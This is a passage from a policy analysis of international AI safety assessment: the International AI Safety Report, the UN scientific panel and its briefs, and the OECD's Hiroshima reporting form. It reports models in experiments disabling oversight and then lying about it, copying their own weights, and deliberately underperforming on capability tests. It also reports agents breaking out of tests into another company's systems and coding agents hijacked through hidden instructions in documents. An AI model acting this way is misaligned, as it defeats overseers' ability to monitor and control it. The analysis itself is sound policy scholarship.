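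Most of the evidence on capability and tendency comes from laboratory experiments. When told to achieve a goal "at all costs", models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own code and weights to a new server. In other experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

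These experiments show that the behaviour is possible, but they provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Researchers designed the situations to provoke it, and the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Models also could not reliably complete some steps needed to spread by themselves, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks. The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but reports that those capabilities are improving.

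Experts disagree much more about loss of control over AI than about biological weapons. Some think it could plausibly end in human extinction, while others consider loss of control implausible, either because AI will never become capable enough or because monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. The International AI Safety Report attributes this disagreement to different expectations about future capabilities, how models will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. It states that expert opinion "varies greatly" but doesn't give the number of its contributors who hold each view, so a minister reading it can't tell whether the sceptics are a small minority or about half.

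Some newer evidence is harder to attribute to a contrived laboratory scenario. Stratfor's *Cyber* (2026) relays an August report from the UK institute that two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, carried out unsanctioned activity during a cybersecurity test and tried to deceive real people in organisations. This is still far from a permanent loss of control.

### The evidence dilemma

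Both findings leave governments with a problem that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change within months, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. A government that acts early may introduce ineffective or harmful rules that are hard to remove. If it waits for conclusive evidence, people may suffer harm that it could have prevented. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, described a similar problem in July, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

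Rules based on training compute are an example of the risk in acting early. Some governments decide which models need extra scrutiny by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power when answering, so a model below the threshold may be more capable than the rule's designers expected.

With biological weapons, waiting for conclusive evidence is probably more dangerous than acting without it. The most conclusive evidence would be an attack, and companies have often released better models by the time researchers have recruited volunteers, run an uplift study and published it.

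One partial solution is an if-then commitment, in which a company or government decides now what it will do if a test later finds a certain ability. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul work roughly like this. Nobody pays for extra safeguards until there is a reason to have them. But this only works if the test finds the ability, and models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

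The case for acting on incomplete evidence also depends on whether a mistake can be undone. A government can repeal a bad rule, even if that takes years and costs companies money in the meantime, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The case is therefore much stronger for open release of a model that might help with a pandemic weapon than for AI's effect on office jobs, where governments can watch employment figures and adjust. The Report sets out both sides of the dilemma but has no mandate to recommend policy, so it doesn't recommend how governments should weigh them.

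### Updates between editions

The writers publish short reports, called Key Updates, between full editions. The first, which updated the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), appeared in October 2025. It covered new training techniques that let models reason step by step and work alone for longer, and what this meant for biological risks, cybersecurity and human oversight.

The second update followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. It noted that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled in 2025.

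Two Key Updates came out in the four months before the February 2026 edition and apparently none in the ten months after it, although there were many developments to cover. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), a web page last revised in June 2026, calls the November 2025 update "the second of 2". Two publications from November 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) and the governance report by Qiao and colleagues, still cite the February edition.

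### How one finding aged

The February edition's finding on cyberattacks shows how much can change in ten months. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI could help with many steps of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long, multi-stage one by itself. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. The strongest counterexample at the time was a November 2025 case in which an attacker used a company's models for 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, while people made the critical decisions. Nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

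The trade press reported this finding as fairly reassuring. TechInformed's headline, *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, summarizes it accurately.

Two months after the Report's publication, Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's simulated attack on a company network, and by December newer models had solved the institute's hardest cyber range. These were simulations, but they tested the ability to keep a long attack going without human help, which the Report had found lacking.

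In September, Bengio, who chairs the Report, told the UN Security Council that uncontrolled AI agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" in recent months (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). The Report's latest edition had said that no such events had been reported.

The underlying trend also sped up. The Report gives the best models a time horizon of just over two hours at a 50% success rate, with a doubling time of about seven months. At that pace, the horizon would have reached about seven hours a year later. METR's estimate in November 2026 was about 40 hours, a working week. Estimates are imprecise at such lengths, but the gap is too wide for imprecision to explain all of it.

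The February edition also reports that most experts agreed AI could not solve problems that require novel insight. In July, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered a recent solution to a longstanding open problem in mathematics.

The February statements matched the published evidence of late 2025, but Bengio and colleagues describe reviews like theirs as "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". A statement that AI "cannot yet" do something needs a date, and a policymaker who reads the Report in November should treat every such statement as a lower limit on what models can do.

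### Company evidence and a British host

A more lasting weakness is that much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from the companies that build the models. In the biology chapter, the only recent study that found substantial uplift is by Anthropic. The chart comparing models with experts on weapons-related benchmarks uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Much of the report's evidence on criminals' use of AI comes from the developers' security teams, who see only the misuse they detect on their own services.

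The asterisks let readers see this dependence, and the Report can often set company results beside academic ones, as with the virology study. Leaving out company data would make the Report worse, since nobody else has most of it. But readers still can't see what a company chose not to publish. Company evidence is most convincing where it goes against the company's interest, as when Anthropic reports that its model could help someone acquire a weapon, and less convincing where a company says its model is safe.

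The British government could also influence the Report's choice of topics or tone without editing the text, because it commissioned the Report, holds the copyright, and employs most of the secretariat at an institute whose research the Report cites. However, the writers have formal control over the text, a third of the secretariat is in Canada, and the Report discusses at length the weaknesses of testing, which is the British institute's main business. There is no public sign that the British government has interfered. A second host government would still make the Report less vulnerable to a change in British policy or a cut in the institute's budget.

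### The choice of authors

Some readers will suspect that the authors were alarmed about AI before they started. Bengio campaigns publicly for action on catastrophic risks, and told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat". Several authors come from organisations that work mainly on AI safety, such as Apollo Research and SaferAI. The Report also dropped bias, privacy and copyright in 2026, which moved it closer to these authors' concerns.

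The contributors hold a wider range of views than this suggests. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have warned that AI could threaten human survival, are senior advisers, but so is Arvind Narayanan of Princeton. He and Sayash Kapoor, one of the writers, are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will arrive gradually. The report presents the sceptics' arguments on loss of control fairly and states plainly that current systems don't pose the risk. If the contributors' worries had shaped the conclusions, the February edition would probably have overstated what AI could do. The events of 2026 suggest that, if anything, it understated what AI could do in cyberattacks.

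The narrower scope is harder to defend on these grounds, because treating the chosen risks fairly doesn't show that they were the right ones. The writers reply that the UN panel now covers the broader effects of AI, so a second survey of them would add less.

### Whether policymakers use it

The evidence that researchers use the Report is stronger than the evidence that it changes government decisions. For example, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, takes its definition of AI systems from the Report. But the Consensus covers technical research and excludes policy, so this example doesn't show that the Report influences governments.

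The organisers' launch announcement said that the findings would inform discussions at the New Delhi summit later that month (PR Newswire, 2026). At the summit, companies made commitments on usage data and on testing across languages. The Report discusses gaps in both areas, so it may have contributed to the commitments, but companies and governments had other reasons to care about these areas. The commitments did not address the most severe risks the Report describes.

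The Report's influence is hard to trace because it makes no recommendations that a government could announce it has adopted. Its influence may lie in helping officials from different countries use the same definitions, or in giving a small ministry a reliable overview that it could not have produced itself. The Report is useful to the many governments without a testing institute, and resuming the Key Updates would make it more useful to them.

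## The United Nations scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The panel that comments on drafts of the International AI Safety Report has nominees from only 29 countries. In August 2025, the 193 member states of the United Nations passed a resolution creating their own assessment body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the Panel"). The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where the Panel presents its findings to governments.

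### What the resolution set up

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI. The Panel is to synthesise and analyse existing research, and it has no mandate to test models or power to demand information from companies. It must give the Assembly one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may add shorter thematic briefs when it considers them necessary.

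The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. The Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and recommends 40 names to the Assembly, which appoints them. He must weigh expertise, range of disciplines, geography and gender, and give "due consideration" to governments' nominations. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and up to three vice-chairs. The Panel can form working groups and consult outside experts informally. Up to twice a year, the co-chairs update the Assembly and hear governments' views.

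Candidates must disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so if appointed. But the resolution doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is a problem, when a member should step aside or whether the public can see the disclosures. It does require donations to the Panel to be public.

Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains some of these gaps in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague text. Developing countries wanted a bigger role in nominating experts and a limited channel for governments to guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should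 be independent of large technology companies, yet Oweke counts four members who work mainly for one of the big American firms. Such members may know things about frontier models that academics don't, which is a good reason both to include them and to publish the disclosures.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's staff, but the UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel's first report left open how the Panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence.

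### The appointment vote

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the scientific panel. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 nominees by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

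According to the Inquirer, the US delegate told the Assembly, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the Panel's members. The first objection is hard to reconcile with the Panel's mandate, because the Panel can't make or enforce rules. However, an agreed account of the facts can influence later rules, so a government that opposes international rules has some reason to worry. The second objection is stronger because, although the UN had published its criteria, governments received exactly 40 names for 40 seats and could not choose between candidates.

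Two Americans, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, nevertheless sit on the Panel, as do Haitao Song and Jian Wang from China. Members serve from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara (2026). At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

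### The Preliminary Report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, four months after that meeting. The roughly 60-page report covers seven areas, including health, education, jobs, security, human rights and child safety. The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026).

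The Panel relies mainly on public benchmarks to assess capabilities. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The best models' score on a test of doctorate-level science rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The Panel also charts METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024, compared with every 6.6 months before. It expected that, if the trend continued, agents would "soon" complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks, and METR's November estimate confirmed this.

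The Panel's main conclusion is that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. It notes that governments depend on developers' own test data, whereas medicines and aircraft undergo standardised, independent assessment. It also describes a possible way to detect deception by training a second program to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can run this check on a closed model only if the developer gives them deeper access than ordinary customers get, so better testing methods will not make up for poor access.

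The Panel considers present safeguards inadequate. Developers of closed models have the most control over misuse, but the Panel rates even this as "currently insufficient". Developers of open-weight models have almost none, because others can retrain the models for malicious purposes. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run harmful commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in documents the agents read. Safeguards also work less well in languages with little digital text, and they may miss local forms of abuse, such as mobile-money scams in East Africa. Having a person check an agent's work at the end of a process does not automatically help. The Panel suggests using people where uncertainty is high or where software can't verify the result.

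Much of the report concerns who controls AI. The Panel counts 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025 (55%), 35 from Chinese ones (33%) and 13 from the rest of the world. If this count is comparable with the one for 2024, China's share grew from about a quarter to a third in a year. The United States also has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. The Panel adds that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. A country that can use foreign models but cannot inspect or adapt them has access to AI but little control over it.

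### How the Panel handles uncertainty

The Panel often sets conflicting studies side by side. In the United States, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, while researchers using Danish data found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so part of the difference could be due to the age of the workers studied.

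The Panel writes cautiously about catastrophic risk, saying that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and that there are no scientific guarantees that agents will follow instructions. Governments cannot infer from the lack of guarantees how likely a disaster is. At the launch, Bengio described two possible futures, one in which capabilities keep growing exponentially and one in which they plateau and other countries have time to catch up (from IPS's *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026)).

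According to a disclaimer, the text represents a "broad consensus" and no member is expected to endorse every point. The disclaimer calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", presumably a slip for "unanimous". It doesn't identify the points on which members differed, so a reader can't tell whether all 40 members or only most of them accept the passage on loss of control.

The final part of the report lists what the Panel could not establish. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) summarises these gaps:

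- the effect of AI on national productivity and on labour markets
- the risk of chemical and biological misuse
- the use of energy and other resources, and the state of global supply chains
- whether governance tools work in practice
- how millions of individual conversations with AI add up to effects on society

Fudan attributes some of the gaps to the short drafting time, but the International AI Safety Report had more time and left some of the same gaps. More drafting time won't provide evidence that companies hold privately or that researchers have not yet collected.

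The Panel makes no policy recommendations. Bengio told reporters that making them would politicise its work and "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence. The co-chairs do state their own opinions, and members serve in a personal capacity and are free to hold such views. Ressa said at the launch that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" were too high. In September, Bengio called at the UN Security Council for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). But a government that already distrusts the Panel will probably not distinguish carefully between a co-chair's speech and the Panel's findings.

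### Thematic briefs

The Panel uses thematic briefs to cover events that happen after an annual report is published. The first brief is about an incident in summer 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel published it on 21 September 2026, about two months after the incident ended. The Panel's web page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, lists the brief's sources as disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

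To publish the brief quickly, the Panel released an "advance unedited version" and promised to post corrected versions on the same page and keep the earlier ones available. Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Trading some scrutiny for speed seems reasonable as long as readers check which version they have. The brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it presents practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options rather than recommendations.

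The brief also uses "loss of control" differently from the International AI Safety Report. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel uses the term for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report reserves it for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that ignores instructions for a weekend, until engineers shut it down, could meet the Panel's definition but not the Report's. Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, but an official who reads both documents could still mistake the difference in definition for a disagreement about the facts.

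Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) strongly criticised the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what their developer had built them to do, taking a harmful shortcut because they had a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. On this view, the failure was the company's, and the usual remedy is legal liability. They also object to language that attributes motives to software, such as a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of receiving no reward. The Panel had said it used words like "goal" and "try" as shorthand for observable behaviour, but the critics think it did not keep to this.

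They have a point about the language. Their complaint about blame is less convincing, since the UN's press release describes neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson of the incident. The brief also discusses liability, including how hard it is to prove causation and to decide what counts as reasonable care. Liability would give companies a reason to be careful, but governments would still need to know whether the training methods that produced this behaviour will produce it again in more capable systems.

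The second brief, in late November, covered how countries can build their own AI capacity. Its main message, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), is that countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build smaller ones for specific tasks. Data has the highest reuse value but attracts the least investment. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN's innovation network, adds that safety protections are easier to bypass in some languages with little digital text, and that countries can check this with test questions written by native speakers. A ministry without a testing institute could do this fairly cheaply.

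Xinhua also reports the claim that this approach lets countries "sidestep many AI risks". That is probably true of some risks, such as dependence on a foreign supplier that can withdraw access. But a country that runs only a small model for its farmers is still exposed to cyberattacks by people who use frontier models. Retraining can also remove the safeguards of adapted open models, as the Panel described in July.

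### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and has no power to regulate. For each Dialogue, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who choose the main topics and write a summary. The resolution puts the Panel's annual report on the programme of every Dialogue.

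The Global Dialogue's first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states. All of them could take part, but some did not attend. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives 163 country delegations, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 170 countries and 4,200 people. Even 163 is more than five times the number of countries that nominate advisers to the International AI Safety Report.

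The Secretary-General, António Guterres, announced on 1 July that the Panel's report was going to every government that morning, five days before the session opened (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). The Panel then presented it in a one-hour plenary between the opening ceremony and the ministers' speeches, according to the timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. More than 30 members were due to attend. Ministries had very little time to read the report, consult their experts and change a prepared position, so the presentation probably had more influence on the discussion than on the official speeches.

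Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists four discussion themes: the social and technical implications of AI, the divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. The session produced a co-chairs' summary instead of a negotiated agreement. According to CADE, the recurring themes were AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children, and international cooperation. The summary also stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. This wording is very close to a section heading in the Preliminary Report, so the Panel may have influenced it. But the resolution had already put capacity on the agenda, and developing countries had raised it for years.

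CADE's list of recurring themes does not include the Panel's findings on deceptive models and weak safeguards, although safety had its own discussion. These priorities are understandable for governments that have neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute. The Panel's second brief then addressed capacity, which had come up often in Geneva.

The next session, due in New York in May 2027, will probably matter more. Its co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation, argues that the new co-chairs should use the Panel's work to guide those consultations. The results feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that first called for the Panel and the Dialogue.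 During the review, the Assembly may also decide whether the two continue. The Panel therefore has only until then to convince governments that it is useful, although its members' terms run until 2029.

### Comparison with the climate panel

People often compare the Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that has assessed climate science since 1988. Both summarise existing research and avoid prescribing policy, but governments have very different roles in them.

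| | UN Panel on AI | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Appoint the members and hear the results | Help set the questions, review drafts and approve the summary | Nominate advisers, who comment on drafts |
| Final decision on the text | The Panel's members | Scientists for the full report; 195 governments for the policymakers' summary, line by line | The writing team and the chair |
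| Usual cycle | One year, with briefs in between | Five to seven years | About one year, with occasional updates |
| Subject | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Climate change | Emerging risks of the most capable AI |

Line-by-line approval gives the IPCC's summary unusual political weight. A government whose delegates accepted a sentence about rising temperatures can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. The officials who take part also learn the science and get to know their counterparts in other countries. Pouget and colleagues say this involvement helps the findings enter national and international policy directly.

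The same procedure encourages caution. When every delegation can object to a sentence, the wording tends towards what all of them can accept, and a government with a lot to lose has a reason to hold out. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise. They consider the danger greatest where scientists must assign likelihoods to uncertain future scenarios. Loss of control over AI is such a scenario. Experts disagree widely about it, and the countries with the most to lose from an alarming sentence include those with the leading developers. Approval also takes time, and Oweke writes that it has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

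Even annual reports on AI go partly out of date before the next edition, and one that took six years, as climate assessments can, would describe models that nobody still used. The Panel avoids this delay because no government has to approve its text. However, the 117 governments that voted for its members have not accepted any of its findings, so the findings lack the political commitment that comes with approval.

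The UN's biodiversity panel, IPBES, offers a middle way. Governments help define each assessment and approve its summary, but usually with less detailed scrutiny than at the IPCC. The cycle takes about three years, according to Oweke. This is still slow for frontier AI, but it might be fast enough for subjects such as education or agriculture, where useful evidence takes years to collect.

### One process or two

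In August 2024, before the Panel existed, Pouget and colleagues argued for two separate processes. The UN would run a broad process modelled on the IPCC, in which governments and scientists would write reports together over several years on the benefits and risks of AI. A second body, led by independent scientists, would write an annual report covering only the risks of advanced AI. They suggested three possible hosts for this second body: the network of AI safety institutes, the OECD and the International Science Council, a non-governmental association of scientific bodies. The two processes could share advisers and present work to each other, but closer ties might slow the expert report or make the UN process less inclusive.

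They warned against a purely scientist-led process at the UN. Such a process could dilute the material on risks, because so many countries would want other subjects covered, and could still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The next year an Oxford white paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), looked for ways the UN panel itself could combine scientific rigour and political legitimacy.

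The UN then created roughly what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. Their prediction about dilution has proved partly right. The Preliminary Report covers seven areas in about a quarter of the International AI Safety Report's length, and it lists chemical and biological misuse, which the longer report discusses in detail, as an evidence gap. But the Panel chose loss of control for its first brief and wrote bluntly about it, so it is probably not avoiding controversial risks.

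The Panel was also faster than their general argument about broad bodies would suggest. It wrote a report in four months and a brief on a major incident in about two months. This is consistent with their claim that involving governments slows the work, since governments had no part in the drafting. It also shows that the UN can host a quick scientific process if member states agree to stay out of it.

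The Panel's legitimacy is harder to judge after less than a year. It has members from every region and an audience of more than 160 governments, which the International AI Safety Report can't match. But the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against appointing those members. Giving governments line-by-line approval of the text might not have helped, because the United States could then have blocked individual sentences, and the Panel's report might well have come out later and weaker.

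The two reports now divide the work by subject, roughly as Pouget and colleagues proposed, with the International AI Safety Report leaving AI's broader effects to the Panel. Neither report includes the proposal's other feature, a text that governments negotiate. At the UN, governments negotiate in the Dialogue instead, where they are to seek common understandings in 2027, after the scientists have finished writing. This keeps political bargaining out of the evidence, but it also lets a government praise the Panel's report in Geneva and then disregard it when negotiating in New York.

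The two processes are less independent than they look, because Bengio leads one and co-leads the other. A shared leader makes coordination easier and is in the spirit of the 2024 proposal, which recommended sharing experts. It also makes agreement between the two reports weaker confirmation than agreement between unconnected groups. Sharing experts may also limit how much the two bodies can publish. The International AI Safety Report's Key Updates apparently stopped in the same year that the Panel published a report and two briefs. This could be a coincidence, but few people are qualified to write such assessments, and both bodies need them.

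## The OECD's voluntary reporting framework for AI companies

Since February 2025, the OECD has invited companies to fill in a public questionnaire about how they manage AI risks, although, like the UN Panel, it cannot demand information from them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have each filled in the questionnaire twice.

### From Hiroshima to the questionnaire

In May 2023 the leaders of the G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) met in Hiroshima and started talks on advanced AI, known as the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP). These led to a code of conduct for developers on 30 October 2023. The code lists 11 voluntary actions, such as reducing risks before release, reporting publicly on what a system can and cannot do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka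 and Socol de la Osa, 2024) describes the wider package that includes the code.

Companies could endorse the code without anyone knowing whether they followed it. In March 2024, G7 ministers promised to monitor the code's use and asked the OECD to work out how. According to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), 20 organisations from ten countries, including AI developers, universities and firms that audit AI systems, tried out a draft questionnaire that summer.

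The OECD launched the finished version of the framework on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that committed to take part. All 13 submitted reports, although Amazon's came six months after the April deadline.

### What a company fills in

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections:

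- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and protecting information
- public reporting on AI systems
- internal governance and incidents
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety and on risks to society
- benefits to society

Companies answer nearly all the questions in free text, including those on how they test whether a model is fit to move beyond development and how they share information about incidents. The OECD has worked on a definition of "incident" elsewhere, but the form doesn't include one, so two companies can give the same answer and mean different things.

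The OECD accepts almost any answer, including "not applicable" or a link to the company's website. It checks that the company is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that the links work, but not whether the answers are true. The company attests to their accuracy, and the OECD publishes them in full on its AI policy website, OECD.AI.

Companies must leave out confidential information, so the reports cannot include the sensitive details that companies are meant to share with trusted governments under the Seoul commitments. The OECD may ask for supporting material in private. It can also remove a company from its list of participants if the company's conduct contradicts its report. Since the OECD doesn't check the substance of the reports, someone else would usually have to discover the contradiction.

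### The first round

The OECD published 19 reports in spring 2025 and had published 25 by the end of the year. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examines the first 24. Nine came from Japan and seven from the United States. Eighteen of the organisations had at least 250 employees, and three had fewer than ten. OpenAI and a preparatory school in South Korea both submitted reports, answering the same questions.

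*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025), the OECD's own analysis, covers 20 reports. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises its findings. Organisations identified risks in many ways, usually by combining measurements with expert judgment. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds. Larger companies looked more at risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on their own sector. An earlier OECD article, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, also noted this difference.

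The summary mentions that many organisations used red-teaming and AI tools to examine their systems, but it does not give the number that let outsiders do the testing. It describes incident response plans, cooperation within the industry and "a greater willingness to share lessons from failures", without giving the number of incidents or examples of the lessons. These findings could help a company that is setting up its first risk team, but a government could not use them to judge whether a particular model is safe.

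Bogen and colleagues were more critical, finding most answers general and hard to verify. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Many organisations didn't distinguish their current practices from their plans, and they described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Large developers, which could have provided the most detail, sometimes provided less than smaller firms and relied on links to their own documents. Hostility to large developers is unlikely to explain this criticism, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon fund the Brookings Institution, which published the study, and one of the study's writers has since joined Amazon.

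### What OpenAI's report adds

OpenAI's first report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), gives fairly full answers, and its most useful new information is about how the company handles incidents. OpenAI logs significant reported incidents, investigates their causes, records corrective actions and keeps the records for its security audits. It informs customers directly, tells regulators where the law requires it and sometimes publishes an account.

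Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed what companies had disclosed about reporting serious incidents. Its *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records "No information found" for OpenAI's reporting framework. Either the reviewers missed the OECD report or they considered its answers not detailed enough to count. The second would be understandable, because OpenAI doesn't explain which incidents are significant, how soon it reports them or how many it has had.

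The report also says that an outside auditor reviews OpenAI's security measures at least once a year, and that a Deployment Safety Board set up with Microsoft reviews launches "in certain circumstances". It doesn't name the auditor, give the results or list the circumstances. Much of the rest summarises documents OpenAI had already published. For instance, the report says that more than 100 outside testers examined GPT-4o and that the American and British institutes had tested OpenAI's models, but the test results are in the system cards, not the report.

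Anthropic disclosed much less through the form. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), 33 of the 39 answers only refer readers to the company's own web pages or documents. Those pages can change. One of them, *Voluntary Commitments*, now describes how Anthropic complies with SB 53, a California law signed five months after the company submitted the report. A reader today can't tell which parts of the page Anthropic was relying on in April 2025.

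The form also can't show whether a company does what it describes. On 9 April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document. An adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that also worked on Bogen and colleagues' study, criticised the major labs for such failures and noted that the labs had promised to follow the G7 code. Nine days later, the OECD published Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The form asks how a company's safety documents cover significant new releases, but the OECD doesn't check the answer against the company's recent releases.

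### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised reporting form in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's presidency of the G7. The revision is meant to broaden participation, particularly among small and medium-sized firms (OECD, 2026). Respondents now identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), and the form marks which questions suit each role.

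The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, down from 39, and many now have boxes to tick. The boxes and follow-up questions make the document longer than the previous version, but small firms can probably complete it more easily because they have less to write and can skip more.

Several new questions on the form matter for frontier AI. They cover how a company decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable, whether any institute from the Network takes part in its testing, and how it limits what its AI agents can do and interrupts them. Another, based on the New Delhi commitments, covers whether the company publishes statistics on how people use its models.

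Tick boxes make answers easier to count than they were on the first form. The OECD could now calculate, for example, how many model developers involve a national institute in testing. But a tick doesn't show how well a company does something. A company could honestly tick the box for "isolated and secure test environments" and still have a fault in the isolation. Agents broke out of OpenAI's tests in summer 2026, which shows how much the quality of the isolation matters.

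The new form follows some of Bogen and colleagues' advice, including separate guidance for different roles and a mixture of boxes and open questions. They had also asked for more quantitative measurements and for companies to identify which parts of their reports an independent auditor had checked. The form has spaces for "metrics used", but a company can name a test there without giving its score. The company can also mention outside assurance when describing how it approves a release, but doesn't have to identify which answers an auditor has checked.

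### Who reported in 2026

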